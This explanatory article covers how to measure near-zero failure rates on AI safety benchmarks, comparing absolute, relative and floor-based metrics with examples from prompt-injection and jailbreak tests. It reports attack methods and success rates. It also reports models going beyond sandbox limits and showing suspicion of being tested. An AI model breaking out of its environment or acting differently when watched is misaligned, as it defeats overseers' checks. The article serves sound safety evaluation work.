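# Choosing metrics for safety benchmarks whose best values lie near zero

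## What safety benchmarks count and why many scores now sit near zero

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system does something harmful. The system might give a harmful answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, or take a harmful action, since many systems now work as agents that browse the web, run code and send email on a user's behalf. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. Security firms, government institutes and academics also run their own tests. Most of these tests measure a failure rate, so the best possible score is 0%.

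During 2026, the best systems scored close to zero on many safety benchmarks. Scores this low make the systems awkward to compare, because a fall from 4% to 1% can be described as a drop of 3 percentage points or a 75% reduction, and sensible people use different calculations.

### From prompts to a percentage

The basic number is the violation rate, the share of tested responses that a judge grades as unsafe. If a system answers 1,000 prompts and the judge marks 40 of the answers as unsafe, the rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. As a formula:

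v = f / n

where f is the number of unsafe responses and n the number of responses tested. The division is trivial. Everything contestable lies in how the testers arrive at f and n.

Safety benchmarks begin with a set of prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a typical set of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, each sent as a single message. Opus 5 gave a harmful response to 3.66% of them. That rate depends as much on the prompts as on the model. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they measure different behaviours, but ordinary office work gives a model far fewer occasions to misbehave than a benchmark made up almost entirely of them.

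A violation rate also depends on the system around the model. The 3.66% failure rate is for Opus 5 accessed directly through Anthropic's programming interface (the API), with no system prompt. On the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic's system prompt adds safety instructions to every conversation, the same model failed on 1.46% of the requests. Developers can add further layers, such as a filter that screens what the model reads. A violation rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the layers that were on.

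The testers also fix an attempt budget, the number of tries they allow per test before the test counts as withstood. In Anthropic's coding test an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 in its extended-thinking mode, with no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. The attacker also got through at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, which is 32.5%. Both percentages are correct and both come from the same run. One has attempts in the denominator and the other has scenarios, and only the first looks close to zero. (How the budget drives the second figure up is a matter of probability with its own arithmetic.)

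Last, a judge decides which responses count as violations. The judge may be a person or another model working from a written rubric. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside the test environment checks whether the injected instruction took effect. Rubrics leave more room for dispute. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noticed some slippage in the harmlessness scores of the models that Anthropic released in November 2026, but suspects that much of the time the model is right and the rubric is wrong. A judge's mistakes matter more as violation rates fall, because they can make up a large part of a low rate.

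When testers write prompts to get past a system's safeguards, the violation rate is called the attack success rate. Such a prompt is a jailbreak if the user sends it, and a prompt injection if a third party hides it in material that an agent reads. The choice of denominator matters here too. In an earlier post on its defences, Anthropic divided by the attacks that each model encountered, because an attack on a page the agent never opened would otherwise count as one it had resisted.

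The safe-response rate is 100% minus the violation rate. Anthropic reports the safe-response rate for its single-message results, under the name "harmless response rate". Opus 4.8 scored 97.46% and its successor, Opus 5, scored 96.34%. This drop of 1.12 percentage points is equivalent to a rise of 1.12 percentage points in the violation rate.

A bound is the best or worst value against which a score is measured. For a violation rate, the obvious bounds are 0% and 100%, but others are possible, and the choice matters a good deal.

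### How these tests differ from tests of ability

Most AI benchmarks measure capability, such as the share of mathematics problems solved or software bugs fixed, so higher scores are better and 100% is the limit. Many of these benchmarks also have top scores near their limit. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 saturated, meaning that the top systems were statistically indistinguishable and their scores were approaching the benchmark's ceiling. They defined the ceiling as the best score any system has reached so far, because a perfect score may be unattainable for reasons unrelated to the systems.

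Subtracting a safety benchmark's failure rate from 100% gives a score where higher is better, as on a capability benchmark. But a system that does nothing scores zero on a mathematics test and gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. Safety testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is when a system declines harmless requests. In Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% and Opus 5 refused 89.00%, so Sonnet 5 is the safer model by that measure alone. But Sonnet 5 helped with only 91.55% of the legitimate security tasks in the companion set, while Opus 5 helped with 99.82%.

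Safety tests also involve attackers who change their approach when an attack fails, whereas a mathematics problem stays equally hard. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that a model can do well against a fixed collection of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. A low attack success rate therefore applies only to attackers with the skill and patience of those in the test.

The last few percent also tend to matter more on safety benchmarks than on capability benchmarks. Once systems solve 98% of the problems in a school mathematics benchmark, most researchers lose interest in the remaining 2% and write a harder one. Akhtar and colleagues remark that saturation of a valid benchmark can simply mean that the task is solved. Few people would call the task solved if a system handed over private data in 2% of attacks, because an attacker can repeat whatever worked.

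### How close to zero the best scores are

Prompt injection is the clearest example, because Anthropic reports it in detail and the rates fell steeply within one generation of models. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8. The six injection rows show results with extended thinking. The last row pools results with and without extended thinking, and equals 100% minus the published harmless rate.

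| Test | What the percentage counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use, no safeguards | successful attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| Browser use, strongest safeguards | successful attempts | 0.08% | 0% |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface, no safeguards | successful attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Coding, no safeguards | successful attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | chance that the attacker succeeds | 0.5% | 0.2% |
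| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | chance that the attacker succeeds | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Harmful requests, API with no system prompt | unsafe responses | 2.54% | 3.66% |

The 0% result, which attracted the most attention, came from a test in which professional red-teamers, hired by developers to attack their own systems, made ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. None succeeded against Opus 5 with Anthropic's "auto mode" on, which screens incoming material and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. The Decoder, for example, reported the zero prominently in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but added that it holds only with auto mode on. With all safeguards off, attackers got through at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate somewhat above zero.

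Gray Swan, a security firm, built the benchmark in the fifth and sixth rows with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the organisers picked from a public competition because they worked on many models. Anthropic obtained the 2.0% for Opus 5 against these attacks with no safeguards beyond the model's own training, which makes it the more reliable of the two headline numbers, even though it is larger.

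Later releases scored in a similar range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. The model's safe-response rate on single harmful messages fell slightly, mainly on requests about illegal substances. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work, had also improved at resisting prompt injection.

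The newest figures concern misbehaviour without an attacker. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by going outside the limits of the test environment, and counted how often the models used resources beyond those limits. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2, which runs on the same underlying model. Anthropic concedes that this makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Some of the fall from 21% to 3.1% could come from the model recognising tests, and the percentages alone don't show how much.

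Scores have fallen for several reasons. The models improved, as the table's rows without safeguards show. Developers also added safeguards. For Opus 4.5, an earlier model, Anthropic measured a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. Tests also become outdated. In the coding test, the attacker had trained against a previous set of models before it was used on Opus 5, so part of the newer model's low rate may come from facing attacks suited to its predecessors. However, the test conditions also favour the attacker in one way, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact scenario or try 200 times unnoticed.

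Anthropic had already retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible value for several releases, so the results could no longer be used to distinguish between them. Anthropic replaced it with the Gray Swan benchmark to regain some ability to compare models. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the new benchmark.

### Where scores remain high

Other systems do far worse on the same benchmark. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from outside Anthropic, 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable OpenAI model in the comparison, and 43.9% of the time against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It tested rival models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, and its own models without any, so this difference should if anything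 have helped the rivals.

A low score on one test does not guarantee a low score on another. Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% on the Gray Swan benchmark but failed in 29.7% of attempts in the browser test with safeguards off. Opus 5 gave no harmful responses to single harmful messages about child safety, yet 14% of its longer conversations on the subject through the API fell short of the grading rubric. For suicide and self-harm, 31% (±9 points) of longer conversations fell short, though Anthropic grades each subject by its own rubric and advises against comparing the two. Opus 5 also complied with 11% of malicious coding requests.

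Longer or more persistent testing has raised attack success rates for other companies' models too. VentureBeat reported that Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for security flaws, found that jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over conversations of several turns. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 on an older Gray Swan test, and attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Opus 4.5 did best of the systems compared.

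### Three systems to compare

A developer replacing one model with the next may therefore see scores fall from 31.5% to 3.70% on one test and from 0.5% to 0.2% on another, and will want to know which is the bigger improvement. In an invented example, three systems each receive an update, and testers run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 prompts, with one attempt per prompt and the same judge throughout.

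| System | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | Unsafe responses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 300, then 200 |
| B | 4% | 1% | 40, then 10 |
| C | 2% | 0.6% | 20, then 6 |

Even if the judge makes no mistakes and the differences are too large to be due to chance, each of the three developers could still claim that its own update was the largest improvement and produce a calculation to support that claim.

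## Absolute and relative change

System A's developer can claim the largest improvement because its violation rate fell by 10 percentage points, more than either of the others. System B's developer can claim it because three out of four of B's failures disappeared. Both claims use the rate before the update (v₀) and the rate after it (v₁):

absolute change = v₀ − v₁

relative reduction = (v₀ − v₁) / v₀

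Absolute change comes out in percentage points. Relative reduction is the share of the old rate that the update removed.

| System | Violation rate | Absolute change | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% to 20% | 10 points | 33% |
| B | 4% to 1% | 3 points | 75% |
| C | 2% to 0.6% | 1.4 points | 70% |

Absolute change ranks the updates A, B, C. Relative reduction ranks them B, C, A.

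The ranking changes because relative change divides by the starting rate. A's absolute change was 3.3 times B's, but its starting rate was 7.5 times B's, so A's relative change was smaller. B's absolute change was 2.1 times C's and its starting rate was twice C's, so B's relative change was slightly larger. Two updates that start from the same rate rank in the same order on both measures.

Absolute and relative change can rank real results differently. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.70%, a drop of 27.8 points or 88%. On the Gray Swan benchmark with one attempt, it fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, a drop of 0.3 points or 60%, so the browser result improved more on both measures. In the coding test, the rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. That drop of 6.5 points is smaller than the browser test's, but the relative reduction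 is larger, at 92%.

### Failures avoided

Absolute change converts directly into a number of failures. An exposure is one occasion on which a system faces a request like those in the test. With N exposures,

failures avoided = N × (v₀ − v₁)

Over ten million exposures, A's update cuts failures from 3 million to 2 million, avoiding 1 million. B's update cuts them from 400,000 to 100,000, avoiding 300,000, and C's cuts them from 200,000 to 60,000, avoiding 140,000. If the three systems get equal use and each failure does about the same harm, A's update prevents the most harm, even though A remains by far the least safe of the three. If C had ten times as many exposures as the others, its update would avoid 1.4 million failures, more than either of the other updates.

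The hard part is finding N, the number of messages that resemble prompts in the benchmark, which is much smaller than the total number of messages. If a service handles ten billion messages a year and one in a thousand resembles a benchmark prompt, N is ten million. Multiplying the benchmark's violation rate by all ten billion messages would overstate the number of failures a thousandfold.

The inverse of absolute change is the number of exposures per failure avoided:

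exposures per failure avoided = 1 / (v₀ − v₁)

The number of exposures needed to avoid one failure is 10 for A, about 33 for B and about 71 for C. This number is convenient for calculating costs. If the change were a filter that cost a tenth of a cent per exposure, each avoided failure would cost 1 cent for A, 3.3 cents for B and 7.1 cents for C.

In medicine, the same calculation gives the number needed to treat, which is the number of patients who must take a treatment for one of them to benefit. Laupacis and colleagues introduced it in 1988, according to *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature*. That paper stresses that the number compares two treatments in one study and depends on the patients' starting risk, the length of follow-up and the outcome counted. Likewise, the figure of 33 exposures applies only to the comparison between B's old and new versions on these prompts,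 with one attempt each.

*Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes* acknowledges that the number needed to treat is undefined when the absolute change is zero. Just above zero, the number is very large. An improvement of 0.01 percentage points, for example, means 10,000 exposures per failure avoided. If the true change is slightly negative, the update causes failures.

### Relative reduction as a multiplier on harm

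Relative reduction is more useful when the amount of use is changing. Total failures are the number of exposures times the violation rate, so

new failures / old failures = (new exposures / old exposures) × (v₁ / v₀)

If use doubles, the failure rate must halve to keep total failures constant. More generally, use can grow by a factor of v₀/v₁ before total failures exceed their original level. That factor is 1.5 for A, 4 for B and 3.3 for C. If B's exposures grew from ten million to fifty million, its failures would rise from 400,000 to 500,000 despite the 75% reduction in rate. Its developer could truthfully report that the model had become much safer, even though it did more harm in total that year.

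Relative reduction is also unaffected by some changes to the test that distort absolute change. If the testers replace a random half of B's 1,000 prompts with harmless requests that neither version answers unsafely, B's rates should fall to about 2% and 0.5%. The absolute change then shrinks from 3 points to about 1.5, although B's update is as good as before, while the relative reduction stays at about 75%. This is an advantage because a benchmark's designers largely decide its proportion of easy prompts.

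In medicine, for example, statins cut the risk of events such as heart attacks by about 20% across a wide range of starting risks (Root and Smeeth, 2017, *NNTs and NNHs*). For a patient with a ten-year risk of 1%, that is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat 500 such patients for ten years to avoid one event. For patients with a risk of 20%, the reduction is 4 points, and treating 25 is enough. The relative reduction is about the same for all these patients, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug needs to know the absolute one. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical trials, notes that relative effects generally tend to be more stable than absolute effects when the starting risk varies.

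It's much less clear that relative reductions in violation rates are stable. An update might block one jailbreak technique completely and do nothing about the rest, in which case its relative reduction depends on how much of the test uses that technique. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the relative reductions in the browser, computer-use and coding tests without safeguards were 88%, 92% and 92%, while the absolute changes ranged from 6.5 to 27.8 points. But the relative reduction was 64% on the Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts, and the violation rate on single harmful requests rose by 44%, so a developer could not have predicted either result from the 92% on the coding test.

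Relative reductions are also easier to combine when a developer adds several safeguards. If B's update removes 75% of failures and a separate filter removes 80% of the failures that reach it, together they lower the rate from 4% to 0.2%. The filter lowers the rate by 3.2 points if it is installed first (from 4% to 0.8%), but by only 0.8 points if it is installed after the update (from 1% to 0.2%). Its relative reduction is 80% in either order. In practice, safeguards often catch the same attacks, and then the relative reduction also depends on the order.

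### Problems at low rates

An absolute reduction cannot be larger than the starting rate. C started at 2%, so even an update that eliminated every failure would have gained only 2 points and ranked behind both A and B. A ranking by points therefore favours systems that started with high failure rates. It also makes steady progress look like a slowdown. If four successive models have violation rates of 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, each halves the previous rate, but the improvements shrink from 2 points to 1 point to 0.5 points.

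Relative reduction has the opposite problem, since it can be large when the failure rate has barely changed. A fall from 0.002% to 0.001% is a 50% reduction, which is larger than A's 33%, but over ten million exposures it avoids 100 failures, while A's update avoids a million. A fall to zero always counts as a 100% reduction, whether it started from 30% or 0.002%.

Rounding can also make the relative change uncertain. The Gray Swan scores of 0.5% and 0.2% are given to one decimal place, so the unrounded rates could be from 0.45% to 0.55% and from 0.15% to 0.25%. The relative reduction could therefore be anything from 44% to 73%. The absolute reduction is between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, which is small either way.

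Relative change also depends on which system's score is the denominator. With 15 attempts on the same benchmark, Opus 5 scored 2.0% and Muse Spark 16.5%. Opus 5's rate is 88% lower than Muse Spark's, and Muse Spark's rate is 725% higher than Opus 5's. A rate can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any percentage. Stating the ratio avoids this problem, since Muse Spark's rate is about eight times Opus 5's and Opus 5's is about an eighth of Muse Spark's.

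Ratios are also clearer than percentage reductions when the reductions are very large. Cuts of 90% and 99% look similar on a chart, but from a starting rate of 4% they leave failure rates of 0.4% and 0.04%, so the second system fails a tenth as often as the first.

### The MLCommons hazard table

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice between absolute and relative change matters. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The study measured how far jailbreaks weaken the safeguards of eight open-weight systems, whose trained parameters are available to download. The researchers first sent every system 24 unchanged harmful prompts in each of 11 hazard categories, which gave a baseline violation rate. They then rewrote the same prompts using known jailbreak techniques and sent them again. One automated judge, built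 from several models, graded both sets of responses.

Their main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = baseline safe-response rate − safe-response rate under attack

The gap equals the violation rate under attack minus the baseline violation rate. It is an absolute change with the sign reversed, so a positive gap means that jailbreaks made the systems less safe. The first three columns of figures below are the published results, and the last is the rate under attack divided by the baseline rate.

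| Hazard | Baseline | Under attack | Resilience Gap (points) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 10.7 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 4.9 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.3 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 | 2.3 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 2.8 |
| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 1.6 |
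| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 1.2 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 | 1.2 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 1.1 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.9 |
| Overall | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 | 1.7 |

Violent Crimes and Indiscriminate Weapons rank first and second by both absolute and relative change. Non-Violent Crimes is third by absolute change, with a gap of 11.59 points against 9.57 for Child Sexual Exploitation, but Child Sexual Exploitation is third by relative change, because jailbreaks multiplied its violation rate by 2.8 and the rate for Non-Violent Crimes by only 2.3. Intellectual Property and Defamation also swap places. A developer who wanted to strengthen the three safeguards that jailbreaks damage most would choose a different third hazard depending on the measure.

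Where the baseline is low, the multiples are less reliable than the gaps. With 24 prompts and eight systems, each baseline rate comes from 192 responses, so the 1.56% rate for Violent Crimes represents only 3 unsafe responses. If the judge had marked one more response to a plain Violent Crimes prompt as unsafe, the multiple would drop from 10.7 to 8.0. With one fewer, it would rise to 16.0. The gap would change by only about half a percentage point either way. Violent Crimes would have the highest multiple in each case, but the 10.7 figure is imprecise.

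Maple and colleagues warn that because the gap is an absolute difference, "high-baseline hazards have less room to move". Their example is Sexual Content, which had the highest baseline and the only negative gap. The caveat is right in principle, but the 100% limit can't explain much here, because the violation rate for Sexual Content could have risen by almost 80 points before reaching it.

More importantly, the rates under attack are similar across hazards, ranging from 14.78% to 22.66%. The baseline rates range from 1.56% to 20.31%, so the size of the gap depends mostly on the baseline. For example, the systems failed under attack at nearly the same rate on Violent Crimes (16.67%) and Sexual Content (17.67%), but the gaps are 15.11 and −2.64 percentage points. Maple and colleagues suggest that hazards with low baselines have more refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to bypass. That is plausible,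 but how they selected prompts also affected the baselines. They kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 systems in a screening round, then favoured those that most systems handled safely. They note that the prompts are not a random sample of each hazard.

The gap is a reasonable measure of how much harm the jailbreaks added but a poor guide to how safe a system is, because a system that failed on 40% of prompts both with and without the jailbreaks would have a gap of zero. Three of the eight systems had negative gaps, which might mean that they were robust, recognised the jailbreak's format, or failed to understand the rewritten prompts. Comparing gaps between editions is also risky. The average fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but MLCommons had changed the systems, prompts, attacks and judge, and Maple and colleagues advise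 against reading the fall as an improvement in safety.

Absolute and relative change are easy to confuse. The paper's summary, for example, gives the average gap as "7.57%", while its results section gives it in percentage points. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that jailbreaks raised the violation rate by 7.57% of its original value. In fact, the rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a relative increase of 68%.

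### How the choice of measure sways readers

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a review by Akl and colleagues published in 2011 by the medical-evidence network Cochrane, covers 35 studies containing 83 comparisons. People judged a benefit to be larger when it was presented as a relative reduction than as an absolute change. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.79, so the true effect on perceived size could be small. Relative reductions were also more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations, and this estimate was more certain, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.81. Health professionals were no less susceptible to these effects than the public.

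Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality. None of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards, and no study involved policy makers. So "75% fewer jailbreaks" will probably impress readers of a system card more than "3 points fewer", but the evidence doesn't show that the wording changes which model a company buys or a regulator approves.

Individual experiments have found some large effects. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* reports a survey that asked general practitioners about a drug that would halve a patient's risk of cardiovascular death over ten years. When the question mentioned a 50% reduction in risk, 68% said they would take it. When it described the same benefit as an increase from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding such a death, only 18% did. The second question gave the two rates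 and also described survival instead of death. A developer makes the same two changes by replacing "violations halved" with "safe responses rose from 98% to 99%".

A relative figure also leaves readers to guess the starting rate. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a real BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%. The other gave the risks as 19 in 100 for people who ate few mushrooms and 9 in 100 for people who ate more. Among the 1,093 readers analysed, those who saw only the 50% figure and had to estimate the higher risk were typically off by 11 in 100, while those who saw the actual risks typically remembered them exactly.

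That comparison is a little unfair, since remembering a number is easier than guessing it. The guesses were accurate on average, with medians of 17 and 9 in 100, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. But 97% of individual readers got the risks wrong, and Farmer and colleagues doubt that the averages would be accurate for small or obscure risks. The violation rate of a particular AI model is very obscure, so few readers would know whether a 75% reduction started from 40% or 0.4%.

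When Farmer and colleagues asked readers who had seen absolute figures for the relative reduction, which was 53%, the most common answer was 10%, the difference in percentage points. The researchers concede that their question was ambiguous, but a benchmark report has the same problem when its "3% improvement" could mean either a relative change or a change in percentage points.

The usual advice in medicine is to report both absolute and relative measures. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends this for any outcome that either happens or doesn't, because neither measure alone gives a complete picture. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials follow this advice, and authors omit the absolute figure much more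 often than the relative one.

Cochrane's reviewers argue that if there is room for only one measure, it shouldn't be the relative one, because relative figures don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms. For example, suppose B's update also raised the share of harmless requests that it declines from 2% to 3%. If B receives a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one, the update adds 10 refusals and avoids 0.03 violations per thousand harmless requests, or more than 300 unnecessary refusals for each violation avoided. That trade might still be worthwhile if the violations are serious enough. In relative terms, the update cut violations by 75% and raised refusals of harmless requests by 50%, which makes the trade sound good but doesn't show how many extra refusals there are for each violation avoided.

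Farmer and colleagues allow some exceptions, and think a relative figure may be appropriate when a risk is small but severe and easy to reduce, as with wearing a seat belt. A filter that is easy to add and halves the very low rate at which a model helps with biological weapons would be a similar case, because preventing even a few failures could matter a great deal.

For most benchmark results, the simplest solution is to report the two rates themselves, with the number of prompts. B's result would be "violation rate down from 4% to 1% on the same 1,000 prompts (3 percentage points, or a 75% reduction)".

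## Shortfall from a bound, and how the bound changes the ranking

The relative reduction divides an improvement by the old violation rate, which makes sense if a system could reach 0%. But if the judge wrongly marks one safe response in 200 as unsafe, even a perfectly safe system will score about 0.5%. Another approach is to choose the lowest violation rate that seems attainable, called the floor, and divide the improvement by the old system's shortfall, which is the distance between its rate and the floor.

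### Origins in development economics

Sen (1981), in *Public Action and the Quality of Life in Developing Countries*, argued that raising life expectancy from 75 to 80 years is a greater achievement than raising it from 40 to 45. Permanyer's *Measuring achievement and shortfall improvements in a consistent way* lists him among several economists who thought that progress gets much harder as a country approaches the limit.

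We can quantify this judgement by dividing each gain by the number of years between the country's starting value and the limit. If the limit is 85 years, the country that went from 40 to 45 gained 5 of its 45 missing years, or 11%, and the country that went from 75 to 80 gained 5 of its 10, or 50%. If the limit is 100 years, the shares are 8% and 20%. The limit changes the gap between the two countries but not their order, because both gained five years.

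*Performance and Inequality in Health* (Apouey and Silber, 2016) gives an example closer to a safety benchmark. One country raises its first-year infant survival rate from 90% to 91%, and another from 98% to 99%. Both gained 1 percentage point, but Apouey and Silber consider the second improvement greater. The infant death rate fell by a tenth in the first country and by half in the second.

Kakwani (1993), in *Performance in Living Standards*, built a family of indices on shortfalls of this kind. For violation rates written as fractions, with a floor of zero, the formula that Apouey and Silber give for his index becomes

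Q = x^(1 − r) − y^(1 − r)

where x is the old rate (v₀ in the earlier formulas), y is the new rate (v₁) and r is a number between 0 and 1. The higher r is, the more extra credit a gain earns for being close to the bound. Apouey and Silber call the choice of r a value judgement, and it has a large effect on the three invented systems. The table gives Q multiplied by 100.

| System | Violation rate | r close to 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
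|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% to 20% | 10.0 | 10.05 | 7.1 |
| B | 4% to 1% | 3.0 | 10.00 | 13.1 |
| C | 2% to 0.6% | 1.4 | 6.4 | 9.8 |

When r is close to 0, the index nearly equals the absolute change, and A is far ahead. At r = 0.5, A and B are nearly tied. At r = 0.75, A ranks last, as it does by relative reduction.

Kakwani also defined a logarithmic version for the limiting case, based on ln(x) − ln(y). It depends only on the ratio of the old shortfall to the new one, so it ranks systems in the same order as the share of shortfall closed. Apouey and Silber don't use it because it breaks two of their formal requirements for an index. The logarithmic version also fails when a system reaches the bound, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Kakwani assumed that this would never happen, but Permanyer assumes that it can, because literacy and school enrolment often reach their limits.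 Safety scores can also reach the bound. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 0% in Anthropic's browser test with the strongest safeguards.

Sen's argument depends on later gains being harder, which is less certain for violation rates than for life expectancy. A system with a low rate may have one weakness left that causes most of its failures. *APort Vault* (2026) is a benchmark in which attackers try to get an AI agent to make payments without permission. Across six categories of multi-message attack, about 34,900 attempts produced 130 unpermitted transfers, a rate of 0.37%. One technique, forged receipts, accounted for 112 of them. A developer who blocked that technique would cut the rate to about 0.05%, and this could well be easier than removing a tenth of the failures from a system with dozens of different weaknesses. So a high share of shortfall closed shows how near a system is to the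 floor but is weak evidence of how much work the developer did.

### How the floor decides between B and C

With f as the floor,

share of shortfall closed = (x − y) / (x − f)

If f is zero, the score is the relative reduction. Raising f shrinks the denominator and increases the score, but not by the same factor for every system.

| System | Floor at 0% | Floor at 0.25% | Floor at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
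| A (30% to 20%) | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| B (4% to 1%) | 75% | 80% | 86% |
| C (2% to 0.6%) | 70% | 80% | 93% |

Every column uses the same systems and test results, but B leads if the floor is 0%, B and C tie if it is 0.25%, and C leads if it is 0.5%.

The tie point for any two systems follows from setting their scores equal. Writing Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the two absolute changes and x₁ and x₂ for the two old rates,

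Δ₁ / (x₁ − f) = Δ₂ / (x₂ − f)

Multiplying out gives Δ₁x₂ − Δ₁f = Δ₂x₁ − Δ₂f. Collecting the terms in f then gives

f* = (Δ₁x₂ − Δ₂x₁) / (Δ₁ − Δ₂)

For B and C, in percentage points, this is (3 × 2 − 1.4 × 4) / (3 − 1.4) = 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25.

Raising the floor favours C because C started closer to it. Moving the floor from 0% to 0.5% cuts B's shortfall by an eighth, from 4 points to 3.5, and C's by a quarter, from 2 points to 1.5. B's score therefore rises by a factor of 1.14 and C's by 1.33. A's shortfall is so large that half a point barely affects it.

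Some pairs never change order. For A and B the formula gives a tie point of about −7%, and since no floor can be negative, B ranks above A at any floor below B's new rate. If two systems have the same absolute change, the denominator is zero, so there is no tie point and the system that started lower ranks higher at every floor, as in Sen's example. If two systems start from the same rate, the one with the larger absolute change always ranks higher.

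The tie point is above zero only if one system leads in both absolute change and relative reduction, as B does over C. The floor can reverse the order even when one system leads on both measures. Whenever one system leads at a floor of zero but the other ends with a lower violation rate, setting the floor at that lower rate is enough to put the other system ahead, because it then scores 100% and the first scores less. Someone who chose the floor after seeing the results could therefore make either B or C the winner without misreporting any data, so testers should fix the floor before they run the test.

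A small floor can change which of two improvements is larger, even when they look very different. With a floor of zero, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 is 88% in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards and 60% on the Gray Swan benchmark with one attempt. The two improvements are equal at a floor of 0.16%, and above that the Gray Swan improvement is larger. As few as one or two false alarms per thousand responses would justify such a floor, though tests with different grading methods need not have the same one.

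The shares also don't add up across releases. With a floor of zero, a system that goes from 4% to 2% and then to 1% closes half of its remaining shortfall each time, but the total is 75%, not 100%. Kakwani required his indices to add up over successive periods, and the logarithmic version does: ln(4/2) + ln(2/1) = ln(4/1). To describe progress over several releases, a developer can compare the oldest rate directly with the newest.

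### Candidates for the floor

There are at least five plausible candidates for the floor. The next table applies an invented value for each to the same three systems. A score above 100% means the system ended below the floor.

| Candidate | Invented value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 33% | 75% | 70% |
| Best system so far | 0.2% | 34% | 79% | 78% |
| The judge's false-alarm floor | 0.5% | 34% | 86% | 93% |
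| A tolerable rate set by policy | 0.8% | 34% | 94% | 117% |
| A human baseline | 1.5% | 35% | 120% | 280% |

A bound of **zero** assumes that every response marked unsafe is a real failure and that developers could prevent all of them. Its advantages are that no system can score below it and nobody can adjust it to suit a result. But if the judge's mistakes keep even a perfect system at 0.5%, zero is unreachable. C started at 2%, so even a perfect update could then be expected to close only 75% of its shortfall.

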